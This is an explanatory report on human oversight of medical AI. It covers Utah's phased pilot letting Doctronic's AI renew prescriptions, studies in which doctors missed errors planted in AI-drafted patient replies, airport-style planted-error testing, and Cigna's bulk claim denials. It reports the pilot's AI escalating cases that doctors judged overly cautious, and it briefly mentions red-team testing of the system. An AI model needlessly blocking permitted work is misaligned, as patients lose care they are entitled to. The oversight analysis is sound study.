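In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends certain rules for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to learn whether it should change them. Utah's legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and one of the office's jobs is to run such a sandbox. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it can't suspend a rule unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. A first term lasts at most 12 months, and the office can end it at any time.

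The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorize renewals. It also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being named as the prescriber. Every renewal carries a doctor's name, but in the later phases this will no longer mean that a doctor has read the request.

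The agreement leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability. That prohibition is a useful safeguard because a company that has to pay for its errors has more reason to look for them.

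### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the name and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it escalates the case to a doctor.
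3. The system asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. If a renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex, the information conflicts or something seems unsafe, it escalates to a doctor.
5. The pharmacist receives the renewal, marked as coming from an AI system, and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

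Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The pilot's weakest part is the information the system works with. Surescripts records show which medicines a patient has received, but not blood tests, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its memorandum that such details matter most in chronic disease, which this pilot covers. The office considered requiring access to patients' medical records, but by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the rule could have shut out many of the people the service was meant to help. It recommended instead that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline both.

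### Which medicines the AI may renew

The list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office decided against making records compulsory, arguing that these exclusions had already removed the medicines for which records matter most.

The original list of 192 medicines included metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and the office's memorandum mentions kidney and thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal. The list also included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Clinical experts had vetted the list and removed several drugs before the launch, but members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards later objected to some that remained.

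In response, the office proposed dropping flecainide and adding safeguards for other drugs. Before renewing the blood thinner apixaban, for example, the system would ask about unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The patient would also need current laboratory results on file and a doctor's visit at about day 90. Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, have since come off the list, which now has 190 medicines.

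Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care cases, which the company's two founders helped write. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed over months or years, so the state had good reason to test the system on renewals before trusting it to handle them.

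### Three phases

The agreement reduces human review in stages.

| Phase | Patients covered | When a doctor checks | Share of renewals checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | All |
| Two | The next 1,000 | After the AI has sent it | All |
| Three | Everyone after that | Every month, after the fact | 5–10% |

In phase one, a person must approve each renewal before it goes through. In phases two and three, people oversee the system without approving each renewal first, so a patient may already have taken the medicine by the time a doctor finds a mistake.

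Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, but *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in March, refers to the first 250 patients. The signed agreement specifies the first 250 patients across all drugs. The state later changed the rule, and each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office has given its approval.

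Under the agreement, doctors review every decision in phase two, and sampling starts only in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases.

Counting by group is a clear improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients renewing mostly blood pressure pills could have qualified the AI to renew blood thinners, even if its reviewers had checked hardly any blood thinner renewals. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, Doctronic will need 2,250 filled prescriptions to move all of them to phase two. But the groups are still broad. The cardiovascular class alone has about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug.

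The contract also has no pass mark. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum rate. The office says that tools in its sandbox ordinarily have to reach a numeric agreement rate before review becomes lighter, but an outsider reading Doctronic's contract can't tell whether 91% would pass. Amsterdam, by contrast, set its criteria before the pilot that led it to drop its welfare fraud model.

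### The first five months

The state published results in May. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second doctor reviewed these cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

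Neither account gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second approved | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor approved | 22 |
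| AI escalated, and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% agreement rate and calls the results very reasonable. But the second review could raise that rate and not lower it, because the second doctors did not review the 655 renewals that the first doctors had approved. Suppose they had reviewed all 720 recommendations and been as strict as the first doctors, who objected to 65. They agreed with 22 of those objections, so they would have objected to about 43 of the other 655 renewals. Both doctors would then have approved about 612 of the 720, or 85%. The same opinions can produce an agreement rate of 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether agreement requires approval from either doctor, the first doctor, or both.

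The state can reasonably reply that doctors disagree with each other too. In *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. The figures fit this claim. On the assumption above, two doctors would reach the same verdict on 634 of the 720 recommendations, or 88%, close to the 91% for the AI. One doctor's objection is therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong.

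The 22 cases that neither doctor approved are more informative. If the objections had been random, the second doctors would have objected to about 9% of the 65 disputed cases, or six. They objected to 22, so the AI probably should have asked for more information in at least some of them. In phase two, it would send such renewals to the pharmacy before any doctor reviewed them. Most would probably do little harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update after about three months, states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

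The overly cautious escalations, 87 in every 1,000 requests, delay patients but do not expose them to an unsafe renewal. The state said it welcomed such caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. It would then renew some prescriptions that it now escalates, and the reviews completed so far would be poor evidence of whether those renewals are safe. A bank's validators would probably treat the tuned system as a new version and test it again.

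Doctronic also has a financial reason to escalate less. Medical Economics reported that the company charged patients $4 per renewal and could offer a free video visit to those the AI did not clear. A doctor's time presumably costs more than $4, so the company would lose money on each free visit. The office, however, says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

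### Doctors who work for the company

The reviewers in the published results were Doctronic's own physicians. They lack the independence that US regulators expect of banks' model validators, because they work for a company whose business depends on the AI passing. They overrode 9% of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything, but nobody has published their detection rate, which is the share of the AI's errors they caught.

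The state could test how reliably doctors catch unsafe renewals by submitting requests from fictional patients, some of them taking two drugs that interact dangerously, and counting how many unsafe renewals the doctors stop. This would be easy in phase one, while doctors still see every case, and no real patient would receive the medicine.

Even careful reviewers would miss errors caused by incomplete information, because the doctors judged each renewal based on what the AI had gathered. If a patient with newly diagnosed kidney disease doesn't mention it, the AI and the doctor may both approve a dose that is now unsafe, and the case counts as agreement. Finding such errors would require comparing a sample of approved renewals with the patients' full medical records.

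The state has started an independent evaluation, and its slides describe part of the work as validating the data that Doctronic reports. This validation would reveal miscounted cases, but it would reveal bad approvals only if the evaluators also reviewed renewals that the company's doctors had passed. Before the evaluation began, an outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

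### What 250 reviews without a serious error can show

Doctors could review 250 renewals and, by luck, find no serious error even if the system makes such errors fairly regularly. If 1% of its renewals were seriously wrong, each one would have a 99% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 250 were fine would be 0.99^250, or about 8%. At an error rate of 1.2%, the chance falls to just under 5%.

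Statisticians usually rule out an error rate if it would produce a sample with no errors less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is called the 95% upper limit. For a sample with no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of reviews, so for 250 reviews it is 3/250, or 1.2%. The results would therefore be compatible with anything from no serious errors to about 120 in 10,000 renewals.

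| Reviews with no serious error | 95% upper limit | Serious errors possible in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 1.7% | 167 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The top row applies to the original rule. If 250 patients made one request each and the AI recommended renewal for 72% of them, doctors would have reviewed only 180 recommended renewals. The 1,250 is the total for the original phases one and two, and the 2,250 is the total for nine groups of medicines with 250 prescriptions each. The limit for 2,250 applies only to all the groups combined. For blood thinners alone, the limit would still be 1.2%, and a mistake with a blood thinner can be far more dangerous than one with an allergy pill.

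The true rate may be much lower than this upper limit. But the calculation assumes that the doctors recognize every serious error. If they caught only half, the limit would double to 2.4%, or 240 errors in 10,000 renewals. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones, and the office admits that it doesn't know how people who choose the service differ from other patients.

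The monthly samples in phase three would be good at finding common errors but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 renewals were seriously wrong. A 5% sample would have a 60% chance of including none of the ten, and a 10% sample would have a 35% chance. Patients and pharmacists might report some of the errors the sample missed, but Doctronic has to report only harm it learns of. A patient who has a stroke two months after a renewal may never connect it with the pills, or may tell only the hospital.

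More reviews before phase two would therefore be useful, especially for the riskier drugs, but requiring 30,000 for each group would take too long. The state could instead keep doctors involved in blood thinner renewals and move antihistamines to later review sooner. The office already says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm, and requiring more reviews for the riskier groups would put that principle into the contract.

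### The licensing board asks for a suspension

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the division, learned about the agreement only after the system was live, more than two months after the state signed it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed a letter dated April 20, 2026, that strongly recommended suspending the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep getting refills without that judgment may stay on outdated treatment for years.

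The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the division and the AI office wrote that the program was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every refill decision. They invited the board to review the pilot's data with them. Their reply is a fair defense of phase one, but it does little to answer the board's concern about renewals without a doctor, which phase one is meant to prepare for.

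The office made a better argument in its May memorandum, where it compared the AI with ordinary practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill, such as a 30-day supply, without the prescriber's approval. The office also cites an estimate linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. If the AI keeps more people on their blood pressure pills, it could do more good than harm even if it makes some errors.

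This benefit is still hypothetical. In its three-month update, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. If doctors tend to approve renewals from a queue without much thought, Doctronic's doctors may also do so when they review the AI's renewals. A fairer test would mix the AI's renewals with ordinary ones and ask outside doctors to judge them all without knowing which ones came from the AI.

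The dispute led to more consultation, but the state did not suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), board member James Sutton complained in June that the discussion should have started with whether to do this rather than how. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board that month to press for strong safeguards. In July, the board still wanted the pilot halted, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the AI office before the state approves them.

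Utah can suspend only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had signaled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the agency not intervening, and the agency could change its position without any new evidence from Utah.

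### After the first year

Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare, and no later phase had been confirmed by December 2026. The initial term ran until October, and in late November the office's Q&A page still listed that end date and described any continuation as the office's decision. Its list of contract changes included the new rule for phase two and the two removed drugs, but no extension.

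The state has widened the program. Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements for refills. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that Utah approved three more health pilots in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. One company may diagnose mild acne and treat it with creams, which goes beyond renewing a treatment that a doctor chose. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators would take part.

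TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned of "scope creep", in which vendors change a tool after it has been accepted, without the scrutiny it first received. The new pilots are a different kind of expansion, because each has its own agreement and review. But the state approved them before there were results on how Doctronic's system performs when no doctor checks a renewal in advance.

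Utah is also preparing permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that the state's AI office posted on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Doctronic's phase one could meet that definition if the doctors really assess each case, but phase two could not, because the doctors read the renewals only afterwards.

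## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Utah plans to let an AI system renew some prescriptions before any doctor reviews them. Hospitals that use AI to answer patients' messages are stricter and still require a clinician to read each draft, correct it if necessary and send it. This protects patients only if clinicians notice the bad drafts. Researchers have tested whether they do by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the doctors caught.

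### From inbox to reply

Most US health systems have a patient portal, a website or app where patients can see their records and write to their doctors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the pandemic drove a 157% increase in messages and that use has stayed high. Biro and Ratwani write in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that a primary care doctor gets almost 50 messages a day.

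In April 2023 Epic, the company that sells the sepsis alarm, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies. Many US health systems have since introduced them broadly, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* puts the number at more than 100 health systems. MHA Online's *Patients Not Told AI Drafted Messages From Their Doctors* puts it at more than 150 health systems and medical offices, and reports over a million drafts a month. Both counts are probably out of date.

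When a patient writes, the software sends the message and part of the medical record to a language model, which drafts a reply for the clinician. The clinician can edit the draft or start with a blank reply. At the site examined in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality of Generative*, the model had access to a patient's medications but not to the notes from clinic visits. The study found weaknesses in information gathering, such as the lack of a suitable follow-up question, in 37% of 139 general replies. A doctor checking such a draft therefore has to add missing information and follow-up questions.

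### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro, Ratwani and colleagues asked 20 practicing primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and one missed a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child.

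Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, Medical Economics reports, and 19 doctors "sent" at least one reply with an error in it. Seven to nine doctors submitted each faulty draft unchanged. For every error, then, at least four doctors edited the draft but left the mistake in, so a hospital could not have relied on edits as proof of careful review.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the doctors called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their mental workload and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. But at least 14 of the 15 doctors who considered the drafts safe had just sent a patient wrong or incomplete advice. A hospital that judged its pilot by asking doctors whether they trusted the tool would have learned very little about safety.

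The simulation was small. The doctors may also have been less careful than at work, because no real patient depended on their answers. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and if errors are rarer in a real inbox, the low-prevalence effect could make them harder to catch.

### The child with ketoacidosis

Diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin, can kill a child who doesn't get urgent treatment. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, as a virus does, but also intense thirst and frequent urination. The message in the simulation described textbook signs of the condition, but the AI drafted a generic reply about stomach viruses. A parent who received it might well have kept the child at home. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged that the draft didn't mention ketoacidosis.

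A doctor could have proofread that draft and found nothing false, because its advice may be good for a child who has a stomach virus. The mistake was a missing diagnosis, and to find it the doctor had to return to the parent's message and ask what else could cause those symptoms. Biro and Ratwani suggest that this is hard once the AI has offered an expected diagnosis, and that doctors may be less critical of a draft that agrees with their own first guess. The British mammogram readers had similar trouble with cancers the AI had failed to mark.

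The two researchers propose that developers highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names. That would probably help with the misspelled medicine but not with the child's case, because the draft never mentioned ketoacidosis. To catch omissions, it might be better to show the doctor only the patient's message and ask how urgent it is before revealing the draft. For much the same reason, radiologists in the Swedish screening trial looked at each scan before seeing the AI's marks. The extra step would use up some of the time that the draft is meant to save.

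Omissions are common in other AI-written medical text too. Biro and Ratwani also used scripts of real visits to test two "scribes", AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the notes. They found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, and the most common error was leaving out something the doctor and patient had discussed. Physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

Because the result for the child comes from only 20 doctors, the share who would catch that error could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Some doctors would also have missed the diagnosis when writing their own reply at the end of a long day, so the draft may not have caused every miss. To measure the draft's effect, researchers would need to give the same messages to similar doctors without drafts.

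According to *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, which was running its own pilot of drafted replies, had warned that clinicians who came to rely on such models could miss harmful errors. Interviews with doctors who use AI scribes support the warning. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most described their approach as "trust but verify", though some admitted that they probably trusted the tool too much. One assumed that it accurately recorded visits held in languages the doctor didn't speak. That doctor could sign the notes but had no way to check them.

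### How often clinicians use the drafts

In real clinics, many drafts go unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health care professionals at a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world used the draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept more than a tenth of a draft typically kept about 86% of its wording. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafting, found that use was low in live pilots and that drafts almost always needed edits.

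The New York staff rejected four in five drafts, but this doesn't show that they were catching errors, because they may have rejected many drafts for their style. The physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones. A doctor who rejects many drafts for being too long may still accept a short one that is wrong.

The time savings are small or uncertain. Drafts cut the New York staff's turnaround time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds per message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But 80% of the drafts were for messages that nobody answered, which means about four unneeded drafts for every reply. If staff spent five seconds glancing at each of those, they would lose the 20 seconds they had gained. At the hospital with 58% use, clinicians wrote faster when they used a draft but spent longer reading before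 they acted, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same.

A larger, newer study is more pessimistic. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context. The researchers compared AI-generated text with real replies, so their conclusion about time is an estimate.

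Many doctors still feel that drafts reduce their burden, which could be a benefit even if they finish no earlier. The extra reading may also be a good sign, because a proper check takes time. If the time per message fell by half after a hospital introduced drafts, it should probably worry that its doctors had stopped checking them.

Many of the live pilots used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, so drafts today are probably better. But Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their simulation, doctors became less vigilant because most of the 18 drafts were fine.

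### False weapons in real luggage

A hospital could routinely plant errors in AI drafts instead of waiting for researchers to do it. Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the weapon, the software reveals that it was a test.

The software also records the share of false threats each screener finds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. Screeners at the airport they studied found 88% of the false threats. Few organizations that rely on people to check AI could give a comparable figure.

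There is some evidence that the tests also keep people alert. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, and the US government keeps its performance data secret, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

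Becker and colleagues' own experiments, in which students searched for letters on a screen, give a better idea of how planted targets work. In one, the researchers planted one of two rare target letters four times as often as the other. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planted targets seem to help mainly by making people expect that kind of target more often. Immediate feedback also improved detection, perhaps because it showed people the targets they had missed.

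But a quarter of the screens in that part of the experiment were planted, and a clinic couldn't ask doctors to answer one fictional patient for every three real ones. At the lower rates a clinic could use, planted errors would be more useful for measuring how well doctors check than for improving their checking.

Hospitals also need to act on the scores they collect. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit, found that US airports had sent incomplete results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA hadn't checked the results it did have for national trends. When it did, it concluded that the tests were effective for maintaining vigilance but of little use for designing training. A hospital that planted errors without making someone responsible for acting on the results could easily end up with incomplete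 or unanalyzed data too.

### What planted errors would cost a clinic

A clinic could send its doctors messages from fictional patients, each with a faulty draft reply. If a doctor pressed send, the software would block the reply and explain the error. Researchers have used a similar test on people who approve a coding agent's actions, by showing software testers a planted command.

The main statistical problem is that a handful of tests can't tell a careful doctor from a careless one. Suppose one doctor catches 80% of errors and another catches 35%, which is roughly the rate in the simulation. The table shows how often each would get a misleading result.

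| Planted errors | Pass mark | Careful doctor fails | Careless doctor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 18% | 13% |
| 20 | 12 | 1% | 2% |

If each doctor reviewed 50 messages a day and the clinic planted one error for every 100 messages, it would take about 40 working days to give each doctor 20 tests. If each test took three minutes, each doctor would spend an hour on them over two months. For 200 doctors, that is 200 hours, or five weeks of one doctor's work. Clinicians would also have to write realistic cases and keep them up to date. This takes real time, but the amount seems modest for a tool used to send medical advice to thousands of people. A smaller clinic could pool its doctors' results to learn whether its review works in general, without judging individuals.

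Doctors may resent being tested with planted errors, particularly if managers use the results for discipline. They could also pass the tests by rewriting every draft from scratch, which would remove the errors but make the AI drafts pointless. So the clinic would have to track how long reviews take as well as how many errors the doctors catch.

### Limits on what one person reviews

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, combines these measurements with a limit on workload. The study addresses groups of AI agents that produce work faster than people can review it, but a crowded medical inbox has the same problem. It recommends that an organization cap each reviewer's workload by risk tier and time period, and watch several indicators for signs that review is failing. Four of these indicators might work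 like this in a clinic.

| Indicator | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the queue | Messages wait until late evening | A colleague is on leave |
| Time per item | A doctor sends a reply five seconds after opening it | The reply only confirms an appointment |
| Override rate | A doctor changes almost no drafts | The drafts are good |
| Detection of planted errors | A doctor catches 7 of 20 | The planted errors were unusually hard |

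Only the last indicator directly measures whether the doctor finds mistakes. The others are easy to collect for every message, so a manager can use them to decide where to plant more tests.

If the load exceeds the limit, Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Slowing down is dangerous in a clinic, because the parent of a child with ketoacidosis can't wait until tomorrow for a reply. A nurse would first have to pick out the urgent messages. The clinic could then delay the rest, or let software answer simple clerical questions by itself, since Reid and colleagues accept automatic handling of low-risk, reversible actions.

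They also suggest a way to find out whether workload causes reviewers to miss errors. The organization has people evaluate past cases with plenty of time, then compares the results with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. If doctors recognized ketoacidosis when they had ten minutes but not when they had one, the clinic would need more staff or fewer messages per doctor. If they missed it either way, the clinic would need to present the drafts differently or train its doctors better. Finally, Reid and colleagues would have people make some decisions unaided, which helps maintain their skills. A clinic that withheld the draft for one message in ten would also learn how long its doctors take, and how well they do, without AI.

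Some industries already have legal limits on how long or how much one person may review. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) states that baggage screeners should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. In US laboratories that examine cell samples for signs of cancer, one person may screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The rule, which ASCT (2012) quotes in a comment to regulators, forbids laboratories from using that maximum as a performance target. Each person also has an individual limit based on their performance, and the laboratory must reassess it at least every six months.

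The individual limit probably suits doctors better. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that mammogram readers mostly improved during a session, perhaps because they could take as long as they needed over each image. A fixed 20-minute rule might needlessly interrupt such people. A clinic could instead compare how many planted errors its doctors catch early and late in a session, and set the limit where they start to catch fewer.

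Automation can also lead regulators to allow one person to do more work, as the slide limit shows. When the Food and Drug Administration approved the first machine to assist with slide screening in 2003, it set a maximum of 200 slides a day, and it set 170 for a later device, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Hospitals may likewise expect doctors with AI drafts to answer more messages, but they should first check that doctors still catch the errors at the higher volume.

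### When reviewers recognize the tests

The most common objection to planted errors is that reviewers learn to recognize them as planted, which does happen at airports. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 test images, and the screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed objects that seemed to pass through each other, and others showed weapons in places where no terrorist would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

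Obvious test images inflate screeners' scores. If screeners found every unrealistic threat, their overall detection rate of 88% would mean they found only about 82% of the realistic ones. Real attackers also try to hide their weapons, so detection of real threats could be even lower. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on the projected images tend to do better on a separate certification test.

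Better tests can reduce the problem. Only 8% of the images with a threat inside a bag looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those with a threat among loose items in a tray. Organizations also have to replace old tests before staff memorize them. The UK aviation regulator requires 10% of the images in an airport's library to be changed when the library is renewed (CAA's *Threat Image Projection*), so most can stay. Live tests can also be unreliable. The TSA sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items, and in 2015 it found that one of its two programs had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably too high.

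Doctors might recognize a fictional patient even more easily, because they know many of their own patients. A clinic could instead plant errors in replies to real patients, but a software fault could then send dangerous advice to someone who is ill. Fictional patients would be safer, and they would be more convincing in a shared inbox, where staff often answer people they have never met. The clinic could base the faulty drafts on real ones that a colleague caught before they were sent, with the identifying details changed. These drafts would look more natural than invented errors, and Reid and colleagues recommend replaying near misses in this way.

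The tests also need to cover different kinds of error, since planted errors mainly help people find similar ones. If a clinic planted only misspelled medicines, its doctors might score well by checking drug names and still miss a missing diagnosis. The clinic could check for this by having a second doctor review a sample of sent replies, reading the patient's message first. If the second doctor kept finding serious omissions by colleagues who passed nearly every test, the tests would be too easy or too narrow.

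## Health insurers and doctors who sign denials in bulk

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied hundreds of thousands of claims without opening the patients' files, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Software picked out the claims and the doctors signed the denials in batches, so they had little chance of noticing a mistake.

### Why a denial needs a doctor

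In prior authorization, a doctor asks the patient's insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In claims review, the insurer decides whether to pay for treatment the patient has already had. Software can approve routine cases in either process by checking that the codes on the form are in order.

Denying a claim on medical grounds is more sensitive, because the insurer is contradicting the patient's own doctor. Many states therefore require a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to review the case first. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records and use their expertise. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". These review requirements cover wrongful denials, the mistakes that insurers have the least reason to look for because they save the insurer money.

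Traditionally, a nurse screened a doubtful claim before a medical director reviewed it. Former executives said that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small bills without looking at them.

### How PxDx worked

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), was a matching rule and not a model that had learned from data. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna hired to find savings, developed it with his team more than a decade before the investigation. It worked like this:

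1. Cigna listed the diagnoses for which it considered each test or procedure acceptable.
2. The software compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis.
3. If the two matched, the software could approve payment.
4. If they didn't, it sent the claim to a medical director for denial.
5. The medical director signed a batch of denials electronically.

Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in bulk over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The denials took about 100 hours in total, but at five minutes per claim they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February of that year.

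Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It also denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The point about timing is fair, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may skip the next test.

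Muney said the list targeted care that was unneeded or even harmful, and that Cigna had a right to refuse claims for it. Nobody has published the share of PxDx denials that were wrong, and a doctor who read the files might have upheld many of them.

But a rule that compares two codes can't take account of a patient's circumstances. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, writing that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Having a doctor consult his records on appeal had not been enough to correct the mistake.

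### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is in court over a different kind of tool. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving the hospital. The patients in the case belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people.

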